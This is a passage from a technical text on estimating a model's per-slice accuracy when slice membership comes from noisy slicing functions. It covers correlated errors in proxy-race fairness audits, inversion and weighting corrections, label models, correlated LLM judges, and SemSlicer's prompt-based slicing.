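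In all four rows the true accuracies are 0.70 and 0.95, and the pattern has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.60. Reporting a slicing function's precision and recall is good practice, but a developer can't determine from them which row applies.

The problem is less likely when the slicing function and the model use different information. In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) examined a model that predicts osteoporosis in older women from their diagnoses, weight and age, and estimated the women's race from their names and addresses. They argued that the model's errors were probably unrelated to the errors in estimated race, because they saw no reason why osteoporosis should be linked to having an unusual name for one's racial group or living among people of another group. They couldn't test this without knowing each patient's true race, so they also calculated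 a worst case in which the errors were perfectly correlated. In that case, with a 20% error in the estimated group shares, the ranges of possible false positive rates for all four groups overlapped.

### Evidence from lending and insurance

The clearest account of how related error enlarges a gap comes from research on lending. US lenders have to show that they don't discriminate by race, but outside mortgages they generally may not ask applicants for it, so regulators have inferred race from surnames and addresses. Earlier comparisons had found that this method exaggerated disparities. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, set out to explain why. (This is not the Chen of slice-based learning.)

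Their first example has two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The rich one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poor one has the reverse. A bank approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a true gap of 40 points. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's group labels each person with the majority group of their neighbourhood, and measures approval rates of 100% for group A and 0% for group B. If the labelling errors had been unrelated to approval, p = 0.7 and q = 0.3 would have shrunk the measured gap to 16 points. It grew to 100 points because the neighbourhood determines both the group label and the bank's decision.

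In the second example, the bank approves group B more often than group A within each neighbourhood, and approves both groups more often in the rich one. Approval is 70% for A and 80% for B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The true gap is 10 points in favour of A, but the auditor measures 46. Both kinds of wrong assignment widen the measured gap, because members of B raise the approval rate of the group assigned to A, and members of A lower the rate of the group assigned to B.

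Chen, Kallus and colleagues give a general formula that separates these two effects. The first part compares people of different groups in similar neighbourhoods, and the second compares people of the same group in different neighbourhoods. If the second part is zero and the first equals the ordinary difference between the groups, the formula reduces to (p − q) × true gap.

They then tested the method on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which applicants had reported their race. Guessing race from the census tract alone overstated the approval gaps between white and black applicants and between white and Hispanic applicants. Black applicants in mostly black tracts had lower approval rates than black applicants elsewhere, so the rule selected the members with the worst outcomes. Ordinary mixing reduced the measured gap, but not by enough to offset this. The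 size of the overstatement also depended on the probability they required before assigning a race. Slicing functions that call a second model, such as the bus detector, also have such a cut-off, and moving it changes which members the function selects as well as how many.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, by Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), separates the two influences on one dataset. They assigned each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters with self-reported race the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. They then inferred race from names and addresses. By self-reported race, black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'.

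To isolate mixing, they replaced each person's premium with the average for that person's true group. The gap by inferred race was then $1.71, compared with $3.42 using the real premiums. Mixing alone would have hidden about a third of the disparity, but related error more than offset this and left the measured gap 29% too high. For Asian and Hispanic voters, however, the measured gap was smaller than the true one, at $1.77 against $2.04 for Asian voters and $3.32 against $3.55 for Hispanic voters.

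Xin and colleagues found that the inferred count of each racial group was less accurate in ZIP codes whose racial mix differed more from the state's, and that the errors remaining after accounting for this difference were still correlated with premiums. Such a correlation is almost unavoidable in their dataset, because premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and gender, and the inference of race depends partly on ZIP code. The correlation might be weaker if premiums also depended on driving records. A similar overlap occurs when a text classifier is tested with a keyword rule, because the classifier and the rule both use the words of the comment.

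### What the counts alone allow

A developer who can't tell whether the slice-label errors are related to the classifier's errors can still work out which accuracies are compatible with the counts. In the first case the errors are unrelated, but suppose the developer doesn't know this. The classifier is right on 495 of the 600 flagged comments and wrong on 105. It is right on 8,880 of the 9,400 unflagged comments and wrong on 520. From careful reading of samples, the developer also knows that 300 of the flagged comments and 200 of the unflagged ones belong to the slice, but doesn't know which comments these are.

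In the worst case, all 105 flagged mistakes are on members of the slice, and all 200 missed members are among the 520 unflagged mistakes. The classifier would be right on only 195 of the 500 members, an accuracy of 0.39. In the best case, it is right on all 500, since the flagged and unflagged groups both contain enough right answers. The slice accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0.39 to 1, and the slice gap anywhere from −0.58 to +0.07, so we can't tell from the counts whether the classifier does worse on the slice.

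For other cases, let T be the number of members among the flagged examples and M the number among the unflagged ones. The lower limit is

1 − [min(T, flagged mistakes) + min(M, unflagged mistakes)] / (T + M)

and the upper limit is

[min(T, flagged right answers) + min(M, unflagged right answers)] / (T + M)

Better precision narrows the range only so far. If the pattern flagged the same 300 members and nothing else, and the classifier got 210 of them right, the limits would be 0.42 and 0.82. The remaining width of 0.40 is the share of the slice that the pattern missed, where the classifier's accuracy is unknown. The developer could narrow the range further only by finding some of those 200 missed comments.

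A larger test set doesn't solve the problem either. In simulations with between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, Wastvedt and colleagues found that larger samples reduced the random scatter of their estimates but left the bias unchanged. Xin and colleagues report that Kallus, Mao and Zhou proved a similar result for fairness measures. When group membership is known only through proxies, the data generally determine only a range for the disparity, not a single value.

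*Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, by Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), gives a simpler limit on the error that depends only on the slicing function's precision and recall. They study a slightly different problem, in which the two groups are known but a classifier has to predict another property that they want to hold constant, such as a comment's topic. The arithmetic within each group is the same as for a slice. If precision and recall are both at least 0.9, the measured rate differs from the true one by at most 0.1. A comparison between two groups, each with its own error, can be off by up to 0.2, which they consider probably too much for a practical fairness test.

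In 95% of simulated runs, the error was less than about half the limit, because the effects of missed and wrongly included examples partly cancelled. But the simulation drew the underlying rates at random from between 0 and 1, so it doesn't show how often real errors would cancel.

Prost and colleagues do identify cases where cancellation is plausible. Suppose a pattern flags 500 comments, of which 300 belong to the slice, so that it misses 200 members and wrongly includes 200 other comments. If the classifier is right on 160 comments in each set of 200, accuracy on the flagged comments is exactly 0.70, the same as on the slice. This could happen if both kinds of mistake fall on borderline comments that are about equally hard for the classifier. The numbers of missed and wrongly included comments also have to be close, so slice precision has to be close to slice recall. A keyword rule with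 high precision and low recall wrongly includes few comments compared with the number it misses, so little cancels the effect of the missed members.

### Precision, recall and F1 of the task

Developers often judge a toxicity classifier by its own precision (the share of comments it marks as toxic that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic comments that it marks), which are separate from slice precision and slice recall. Wastvedt and colleagues write such metrics in a general form, as the share of examples meeting one condition that also meet another. For accuracy, every example meets the first condition. For recall, only toxic comments meet it, and for precision, only comments that the classifier marks as toxic do.

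The formula holds inside any such subset, as long as p and q are the shares of slice members within that subset. For recall, p is the share of flagged toxic comments that belong to the slice, and for precision, it is the share of flagged comments marked as toxic that belong to the slice.

F1 needs one more step. It can be written as

F1 = 2 × (toxic comments marked as toxic) / (comments marked as toxic + toxic comments)

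The pooled F1 of two groups is the average of their separate F1 scores, weighted by each group's share of the F1 denominator. So p for F1 is the slice's share of that denominator among the flagged comments.

Suppose the slice contains 100 toxic comments. The classifier marks 70 of them and wrongly marks 120 harmless comments, for the same total of 150 mistakes as before. In the rest of the data, it marks 855 of the 950 toxic comments and wrongly marks 380 harmless ones. The looser pattern flags 60% of every kind of comment in the slice and about 3% of every kind outside it, so for every metric, the pattern's errors are unrelated to whether the classifier is right.

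| Metric | Slice | Rest | True gap | p | q | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.950 | −0.250 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −0.120 |
| Recall | 0.700 | 0.900 | −0.200 | 0.67 | 0.04 | −0.125 |
| Precision | 0.368 | 0.692 | −0.324 | 0.75 | 0.06 | −0.222 |
| F1 | 0.483 | 0.783 | −0.300 | 0.72 | 0.05 | −0.199 |

The gap in recall shrinks less than the gap in accuracy because toxic comments are twice as common in the slice as elsewhere. Only half of all flagged comments belong to the slice, but 60 of the 90 flagged toxic comments do. If toxic comments were rarer in the slice than outside it, the gap in recall would shrink more than the gap in accuracy.

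The independence condition also depends on the metric. For recall, the classifier has to mark the same share of the slice's toxic comments whether or not the pattern flags them. A pattern made up of slurs would probably violate this condition badly, because it flags openly abusive comments, which almost any classifier marks, and misses politely worded ones. Errors can also meet the condition for accuracy but not for recall, if the classifier does better on the toxic comments that the pattern flags and worse on the harmless ones, so that the two differences cancel in the accuracy.

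### Comparing two models

Often a developer only wants to know whether a new version of the model is more accurate on a slice than the old one, not its exact accuracy there. With unrelated error, p and q for accuracy depend on the slicing function and the data, so the factor is the same for both versions. Lamy and colleagues prove their result for any model, so the version with the larger true gap will also have the larger measured gap.

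The same is not true of flagged accuracy, which is the number that most tools report. Suppose a new version of the classifier raises accuracy on the slice from 0.70 to 0.78 but lowers it on the rest from 0.95 to 0.85. With the looser pattern, flagged accuracy falls from 0.825 to 0.815, because half of the flagged comments come from outside the slice. The developer would see a small decline even though accuracy on the slice rose by eight points. The measured gap would correctly shrink, from −0.12 to −0.03, but most of that change comes from the new version doing worse outside the slice.

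Even the order of the gaps is less certain for the classifier's precision and F1. For those metrics, p and q depend on which comments each version marks as toxic, so the two versions have different factors.

Even when slice-label errors are related to model errors, a comparison of two model versions is still right if the new version improves equally on the members the slicing function catches, the members it misses and the examples it wrongly flags. This follows from a condition that Prost and colleagues call model closeness, applied to two models instead of two groups. Slice precision and recall can then be poor without affecting the measured improvement, because both versions are tested on the same flagged examples.

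This condition fails when a developer finds a weak slice and uses the same keyword rule to collect more training examples for it, which is a common way of improving a model. The new version is likely to improve most on comments that contain the keyword. Suppose the rule has no false positives and catches 300 of the slice's 500 members. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.85 on those 300 and stays at 0.70 on the other 200, the developer measures an improvement of 15 points, but accuracy on the whole slice has improved by only 9. Testing with a second rule that uses different evidence would reveal some of the difference.

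Zhu and colleagues used a program to predict defendants' race from their last names in COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset often used to study racial bias. On two fairness measures, random forests showed smaller disparities than decision trees under the predicted labels but larger ones under the recorded labels. Some models with a true disparity above 0.10 appeared to have one of only 0.02. The simpler of the two measures compares how often the model gives each group a certain prediction. With two groups and one set of predicted labels, label errors unrelated to the model's predictions could not have reversed the order on this measure. Related errors are therefore the most likely explanation, although chance or the mixing of more than two racial groups could have contributed.

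## Correcting per-slice results for slice-label errors

The developer of the toxicity classifier can correct the accuracy measured on flagged comments to estimate the accuracy on the slice. Algebra is enough if the pattern's errors are unrelated to the classifier's. Otherwise, the developer needs further evidence about which comments belong to the slice.

### Inverting the mixture

Flagged accuracy, A1, and unflagged accuracy, A0, are both mixtures of the true accuracies a1 and a0, in proportions set by p and q. That makes two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

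a1 = [(1 − q)·A1 − (1 − p)·A0] / (p − q)

a0 = [p·A0 − q·A1] / (p − q)

The developer computes A1 and A0 from the test set, then estimates p by reading a sample of flagged comments and q by reading a sample of unflagged ones. For the looser pattern with unrelated errors, A1 is 0.825, A0 is 0.945, p is 0.50 and q is 0.021. The formula gives 0.70, which is the classifier's true accuracy on the slice.

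It helps to picture the calculation as a graph, with the share of slice members in a group along the bottom and accuracy up the side. The unflagged comments are a point at (0.02, 0.945) and the flagged comments a point at (0.50, 0.825). A straight line through both, continued to a share of 1, reaches 0.70. No group of comments in the data consists only of members, so the answer is an extrapolation, and it becomes less reliable as the two points move closer together. If p and q are known exactly,

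variance of a1 = [(1 − q)² × variance of A1 + (1 − p)² × variance of A0] / (p − q)²

Halving p − q therefore roughly quadruples the variance. With 600 flagged comments, A1 has a standard error of 0.016. Inversion doubles it to 0.032, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.76. If p were 0.10 and q were 0.02, the standard error would be 0.13 and the interval would be 0.44 to 0.96.

Mistakes in p add to this. After reading only 50 comments, the developer could easily put precision at 0.40 or 0.60 instead of 0.50, which would change the result to 0.64 or 0.74. The missed share, q, matters much less. Setting it to zero, as if the pattern missed nobody, gives 0.705. This also means that the 200 missed members contribute almost nothing to the result. The formula assumes that the classifier does as well on them as on the members the pattern catches.

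The correction fails when that assumption is false. If the pattern catches the easy members, inversion returns 0.86, which is only slightly closer to the truth than the flagged accuracy of 0.90. If it catches comments with a misleading word, inversion returns 0.24, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.60. The formula assumes that the classifier is as accurate on wrongly flagged comments as on other non-members, so it counts against the members mistakes that the classifier made on comments like the one about traffic in Islamabad. The wrong result usually looks reasonable, but sometimes it is obviously impossible. If the classifier had been right on only 90 of the 300 wrongly flagged comments, the formula would have returned an accuracy of −0.07.

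Epidemiologists have long used the same algebra to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In that setting, the denominator is J, the grader's accuracy on right answers plus its accuracy on wrong answers, minus 1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the effect of measuring a grader's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, and reusing the rates made the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

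Slice precision and missed share are risky to reuse too, because both depend on how common the slice is. Suppose the developer reuses p and q from the original test set on a site where 20% of comments mention the religion. The pattern still flags 60% of members and about 3% of other comments, but its precision is now 0.83. Inversion with the old values gives 0.55 instead of 0.70. Slice recall and the share of non-members flagged are more likely to stay the same, and the developer can use them with the new size of the slice to calculate new values of p and q. Mandoline, a method for predicting performance on new data, uses correction matrices that extend this algebra to several slices.

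### Checking membership by hand

The developer can avoid any assumption about the errors by reading a random sample of the flagged comments and another of the unflagged ones, and deciding whether each comment belongs to the slice. Scaling up the counts from each sample gives an estimate of how many comments in the whole test set belong to the slice, and how many of those the classifier got right.

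Take the case in which the pattern catches the easy members. The developer reads all 600 flagged comments and finds 300 members, 255 of them classified correctly. Then the developer reads 1,000 of the 9,400 unflagged comments and finds about 21 of the 200 missed members, 10 of them classified correctly. Each comment in that sample stands for 9.4, so the estimates are

members = 300 + 21 × 9.4 = 497

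members classified correctly = 255 + 10 × 9.4 = 349

and accuracy on the slice is 349/497, or 0.70. Inversion gave 0.86 on the same data.

Only 21 of the 1,000 unflagged comments turn out to belong to the slice, which leaves a margin of error of about 0.09 either way. Cutting it to 0.05 would take about 2,500 unflagged comments. At the crowdworkers' rate that Yang's team estimated, 1,000 readings cost $72. X-rays would cost far more because they need a radiologist. The method doesn't work for very rare slices. If a slice has ten members in 10,000 examples and the function misses four, a sample of 1,000 unflagged examples will probably contain none of the four.

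The developer can reduce the margin of error without reading more comments by using the record of which comments the classifier got wrong. In this example, it made 565 mistakes on unflagged comments, and 105 of those comments are missed members. Of the 8,835 unflagged comments it got right, only 95 are missed members. If the developer reads all 565 mistakes and a random 435 of the comments the classifier got right, the total is still 1,000 readings, but the margin of error falls from about 0.09 to about 0.05. Each mistake then counts once, and each sampled comment that the classifier got right counts about 20 times, because it represents about 20 comments. Leaving out these weights would repeat the error of the developer who added 40 members found by browsing the model's mistakes. Whoever reads the comments should also get them in shuffled order, without being told which ones the classifier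 got wrong.

Zhu and colleagues derive a matrix form of the inversion in which the error rates for the group labels can differ with the model's prediction. If a developer similarly measures p and q separately among the model's right and wrong answers, the correction no longer requires the slice-label errors to be unrelated to the model's errors.

Hand labels can also correct a total without using error rates. To estimate how common the slice is, the developer could run the pattern on the whole dataset, hand-check a random sample, and subtract the pattern's average overcount in that sample from the share of the dataset it flags. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples it has a smaller variance than inversion with error rates from the same hand labels. Their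 formulas give the following standard errors for the looser pattern and a slice that makes up 5% of the data, when the developer hand-checks 1,000 of the 10,000 comments.

| Method | Standard error of the slice's share |
|---|---|
| Inversion | 1.2 percentage points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.75 |
| The 1,000 hand labels alone | 0.69 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.60 |

The tuned version gives the pattern less weight when the pattern predicts true membership less accurately. Without that adjustment, both corrections do worse here than ignoring the pattern and counting the hand labels.

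### Choosing which examples to check

With random sampling, people waste time reading comments that plainly don't belong to the slice. In active learning, a program picks the examples for a person to label, usually those it is least sure about, and retrains after each batch. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) applied this to slice membership in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. They took a public collection of online comments with existing slice labels, hid the labels, and revealed each one only when the program picked that comment. They trained a small classifier to predict membership from the numbers that Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model, computes internally as it processes a comment.

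Their main example is a slice called "disagree", one of several based on readers' reactions to comments. A small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy on it with 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. That figure is the network's best test result at any point, so it is somewhat optimistic. Requesting labels for uncertain examples worked better than requesting them for random examples or for as varied a set as possible. Slices with characteristic vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. For "disagree" and "sad", a simpler classifier hardly improved within the first 1,000 labels.

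Accuracy is a poor measure of a slicing function when the slice is rare. The looser pattern flags 300 of the 10,000 comments by mistake and misses 200 members, so its accuracy is 95%. A function that never flags anything would have the same accuracy, because it would miss all 500 members. On a slice of that size, a detector with 85.8% accuracy would make 1,420 mistakes. Even if it found every member, its precision would be 500 out of 1,920, or 0.26. On a slice that makes up half the data, 85.8% would be a good result. Zhang's team report accuracy without saying how common "disagree" is, so a developer can't work out p and q from their figure.

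The labels that such a program collects also cannot replace the two random samples, because it picks borderline comments by design, and the classifier's accuracy on those may be quite different from its accuracy on the whole slice. Active learning is better used to improve the slicing function, which the developer then measures on fresh random samples.

### Weighting by probability of membership

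Some slicing functions compute a score before they answer yes or no, as the bus detector does. Instead of cutting the score off at 0.5, a developer can turn it into a probability of membership, π, and let each example count in proportion:

slice accuracy = (sum of π over the examples the model gets right) / (sum of π over all examples)

The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that about 30% of the examples with π = 0.3 belong to the slice. Raw scores are seldom calibrated. When Chasalow and colleagues scored surnames by their resemblance to a list of Asian names, "Lee" scored high, although most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. The score didn't reflect how few Asian voters Florida has. A developer can calibrate a score by hand-checking a random sample from each band of scores.

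Good probabilities work well for estimating group sizes. In the same Florida data, assigning every voter to the most likely group overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, while adding up probabilities understated it by 1.4. Probabilities are less reliable for comparing groups. For example, if every comment that the looser pattern flags gets a probability of 0.50 and every other comment gets 0.021, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated and add up to exactly 500 members. But in the unrelated-error case, the accuracy weighted by these probabilities is 0.87, which is further from the true 0.70 than the unweighted accuracy on flagged comments, 0.825.

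Wastvedt and colleagues derived a formula that locates the problem. Let v be the model's overall accuracy, W the weighted estimate and w the slice's share of the data. Let ε be the average of π − s(x) over the examples the model gets right, and ε′ the same average over those it gets wrong. In large samples,

W − a1 = [(1 − W)·v·ε − W·(1 − v)·ε′] / w

In the example, members make up 24% of the classifier's mistakes, but the average probability among those mistakes is only 10%, so ε′ is −0.14. Among the right answers, the probabilities are slightly too high, and ε is 0.009. The two errors cancel over the whole dataset, so calibration looks perfect, but both raise the estimate, by a total of 0.17. The bias disappears if the developer hand-checks enough comments to calibrate the probabilities separately for right and wrong answers, because ε and ε′ are then both zero.

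Without such checks, Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a range of values for ε and ε′ and reporting the range of corrected results. In their simulations, a range of ±0.03 was wide enough even when the outcome depended strongly on group membership, but each group made up about half the data. For a slice containing 5% of the data, that range would not include the actual ε′ of −0.14.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) compares the different assumptions behind weighting and inversion. Weighting is right if, among examples with the same evidence of membership, the model does equally well on members and non-members. Inversion is right if the evidence is unrelated to how well the model does among members, and also among non-members. The four cases of the looser pattern show how much the result depends on which method is used. True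 accuracy on the slice is 0.70 in every row.

| What the pattern catches | Flagged accuracy | Inversion | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair cross-section | 0.825 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Easy members | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Comments with a misleading word | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Members with no extra difficulty | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Weighting does well in the third row because a misleading word causes classifier errors whether or not the comment belongs to the slice. The classifier is right on 60% of the flagged members and 60% of the wrongly flagged comments, as the method assumes. Neither method helps in the second or fourth row, where most of the error comes from members that the pattern misses.

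McCartan and colleagues argue that, for race, the assumption behind inversion is usually more believable than the one behind weighting. People called Smith who live in the same area may well vote differently depending on their race, whereas white voters there called Smith probably vote much like white voters called Thomas. They tested this on North Carolina's voter file, which records race. The share of registered Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points between Black and white voters. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, while their own method, BIRDiE, which uses the assumption behind inversion, gave 48.5.

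BIRDiE is close to inversion with many more points on the graph. Each surname has its own racial make-up and rate of Democratic registration, and the method finds the group rates between 0 and 1 that best fit all the surnames. A developer with a graded membership score can similarly sort comments into bands, plot accuracy against the share of members in each band, and extend the line to 1. The extra points also allow a partial check. If the slice-label errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the points should lie on a straight line apart from sampling error, so a clear bend is a reason not to trust the result, though a straight line doesn't prove that the errors are unrelated.

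### Combining several functions

A developer who can hand-check only a few examples can write several functions for the same slice and combine them with a label model, as in data programming. The label model of Ratner and colleagues finds the function accuracies that make the observed pattern of votes most likely. They designed it for task labels, but the same mathematics applies to slice membership.

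Three functions are enough to show how agreement rates can be used to estimate accuracy. Suppose functions 1, 2 and 3 are right about slice membership 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, are equally accurate for members and non-members, and make mistakes independently. The developer knows none of this, but can count how often each pair agrees. Functions 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Functions 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and functions 2 and 3 agree 62%.

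Now rescale every rate r to 2r − 1, so that a coin toss scores 0 and perfection scores 1. The agreement rates become 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use the fact that each of these numbers is the product of the two functions' rescaled accuracies. Multiplying the two agreements that involve function 1 and dividing by the third leaves the square of its own rescaled accuracy:

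0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, which converts back to an accuracy of 0.90. The other two accuracies are calculated the same way. The equations would fit equally well if the functions were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the developer has to assume that most of the functions are better than chance.

This version has a serious flaw for rare slices. Slicing functions typically miss many members but wrongly flag few other examples, so they are not equally accurate on the two groups. Suppose three independent functions each catch 60% of the members of a 5% slice and flag 3% of everything else. Any two agree on 92% of comments, mostly because both leave ordinary comments unflagged. The three-way calculation puts each function's accuracy at 0.96, close to the true 0.95. But anyone who read that number as recall, the chance of catching a member, would think it was 0.96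 instead of 0.60.

A fuller model gives each function its own recall and its own rate of false flags. Statisticians call it the Dawid–Skene model, after a 1979 paper. With three functions it has seven unknowns: three recalls, three false-flag rates and the size of the slice. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, and since the eight shares must add up to 1, the data supply seven independent numbers. That is just enough. For the three functions above, the counts in a test set of 10,000 would be roughly these:

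| Functions that flag the comment | Comments | Slice members | Probability of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 108 | 108 | over 0.99 |
| Two | 241 | 216 | 0.90 |
| One | 948 | 144 | 0.15 |
| None | 8,702 | 32 | 0.004 |

The model estimates the last two columns from the pattern of flags alone. Selecting the comments that at least two functions flag gives a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.65. If the functions' mistakes are also unrelated to the classifier's, accuracy on those comments is 0.72, close to the true 0.70. The developer can also use the probabilities in the line-fitting version of inversion.

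Zhu and colleagues use three noisy predictors of race in much the same way, but solve the equations separately for each prediction of the model under test, so the predictors' error rates can depend on what the model predicts. They prove that three suitable predictors are enough, and that the predictors can be weak. In one of their experiments on the COMPAS data, the predictors' accuracy was only about 69%. For a slice, the developer would fit the label model once to the comments the classifier gets right and once to those it gets wrong.

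Simple ways of combining functions do well in tests. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods by training classifiers on the combined labels, and majority vote and Dawid–Skene did best. The test most like a rare slice used sentences from websites' terms of service, sorted into nine classes, with more than 90% of the sentences in one class. After further training on 200 hand labels, the classifiers had an average F1 of 0.58 with majority vote, 0.57 with Dawid–Skene, and 0.35 with the three-way method of Fu and colleagues, which was no better than training on the 200 hand labels alone. The flaw with rare classes may explain the low score, though the test measured the final classifier and not the estimates of the functions' accuracy.

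A developer can also measure each function's accuracy on hand-labelled examples instead of inferring it from how often the functions agree. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) does this and finds that hundreds to thousands of labels are enough. It still assumes that the functions are independent when it combines their votes.

### When the functions share their mistakes

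A label model estimates accuracy from agreement, but functions also agree when they make the same mistakes. Suppose functions 1 and 2 always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, while function 3 is independent and right 90% of the time. The rescaled agreements are 1, 0.32 and 0.32. The three-way calculation then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for functions 1 and 2 and only 66% for function 3. Majority vote doesn't solve the problem, because functions 1 and 2 always outvote function 3.

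Functions for one slice tend to overlap because the same person writes them with the same examples in mind. Suppose 300 of the 500 comments in the slice name the religion and 200 only allude to it. The developer writes three keyword functions, each of which catches 90% of the comments that name it, none of the others, and nothing outside the slice. The label model estimates that the slice has 300 members and that each function has a recall of 0.90. The true recall is 0.54. The votes contain no evidence that the other 200 comments belong to the slice, because every function treats them like ordinary comments. If the comments that name the religion are the easy ones to classify, the classifier's estimated accuracy on the slice is 0.85, the same as one perfectly precise keyword rule would have given.

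Switching to stronger models as functions doesn't guarantee independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

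effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a higher correlation, 0.56, among three leading models from different companies, each over 90% accurate. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, so a weaker judge can add more new information than another strong one.

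Drawing on different kinds of evidence is probably the best protection. *SALUS* (2026) describes a system that combines functions to find wrong reference answers in a database-query benchmark. Functions that used different types of signal had an average correlation of 0.08, and dropping any one type lowered the F1 of error detection by up to 0.04. For the religion slice, the developer might combine a keyword pattern with the article's topic and a record of which groups each commenter usually writes about. Low correlation between votes is encouraging but not conclusive, because functions that are little better than guessing also have low correlations.

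The label model can also include the dependence between functions. Ratner and colleagues let users declare that two functions are similar, or that one corrects another. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) also allows the links between judges to differ between the two classes. That suits slices, where functions may miss the same members without wrongly flagging the same non-members. However, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) showed in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* that adding links that don't exist can cause substantial errors, even when the links look sensible.

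No model of the votes can recover members that every function misses, but checking a small sample by hand can reveal that they exist. In the example with three keyword functions, about 9,700 comments receive no flag, and under the label model the expected number of members among them is less than one. A random sample of 200 of those comments would contain about four members.

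## Language models as slicing functions

A keyword pattern misses comments that refer to Muslims without using any of the words on its list. Instead of extending the list, a developer can write the criterion as a question and have a language model answer it for every comment. In outline:

```python
def about_muslims(x):
    answer = model("Is the text related to Muslims? "
                   "Answer only yes or no. Text: " + x.text)
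    return answer.strip().lower().startswith("yes")
```

Like any other slicing function, this one has a slice precision and a slice recall. Its last line treats every answer that doesn't start with "yes" as a no. If the model refuses to discuss an abusive comment, that comment is left out of the slice, so the developer should count the answers that are neither yes nor no.

### How SemSlicer builds a prompt

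Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer, an open-source Python library that turns a criterion such as "Muslim" into a prompt for a language model. In their 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models available, helps write the prompt, and FLAN-T5-XXL, a much smaller model, applies it to the whole dataset. Nearly all the calls happen at this second stage, so using a cheap model there saves the most money.

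SemSlicer starts by turning the user's criterion into an instruction. If the criterion is only a word or two, the library puts it into a template question about whether the text is related to that concept. If the user gives a longer description, GPT-4 can write the question. The user can then edit the wording, ask GPT-4 to criticise and revise it, or do both.

The prompt can also include a few texts with the right answers filled in. SemSlicer takes eight texts from the dataset, either at random or by sorting the dataset into eight clusters of similar texts and taking one from each. GPT-4 or the small model then answers the question for these eight. If only 0.5% of the dataset belongs to the slice, a random sample of eight will contain no members 96% of the time, and every answer in the prompt will then be "no". SemSlicer can therefore have GPT-4 write extra members of the slice in the style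 of the sampled texts.

Finally, FLAN-T5 answers the question for every text. Yang's team had it give only the answer, because writing out its reasoning first would take much longer. They also set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the same prompt always produces the same slice. But writing the prompt still involves chance. When they repeated the whole process five times for seven slices, the F1 of a single slice varied by as much as 0.14.

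### Accuracy and cost in the 2024 test

Yang's team tested nine versions of this process on 26 slices whose members were already known. Eight slices came from 6,000 CivilComments texts, based on the group each comment mentions. Seven came from HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test comments that its creators wrote about particular groups. The 196 hotel-review sentences supplied six more, and 6,000 Amazon reviews supplied five, based on product category. The table shows seven of the nine versions and the cost of finding one slice among 6,000 comments.

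| How SemSlicer made the prompt | Average F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Template, revised by GPT-4 | 0.582 | $0.26 |
| Question written by GPT-4 | 0.626 | $0.26 |
| Template alone | 0.630 | $0.26 |
| Template, eight examples answered by the small model | 0.699 | $1.68 |
| Template, eight examples answered by GPT-4 | 0.716 | $1.69 |
| Question edited by a person | 0.719 | $8.13 |
| Question edited by a person, eight examples answered by GPT-4 | 0.759 | $9.56 |

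Even the most expensive version of SemSlicer cost a small fraction of the $432 that crowdworkers would charge. SemSlicer took 7 to 16 minutes on two graphics processors.

Adding examples to the template raised average F1 by about 0.07. Choosing them from different clusters made no difference, and adding synthetic ones lowered the average to 0.689, perhaps because they were unlike the real texts. Having GPT-4 revise the template could lower F1 sharply, from 0.96 to 0.24 on hotel sentences about price and from 0.80 to 0.22 on HateCheck comments about immigrants. When one of the researchers helped with the wording, F1 on both slices was above 0.94.

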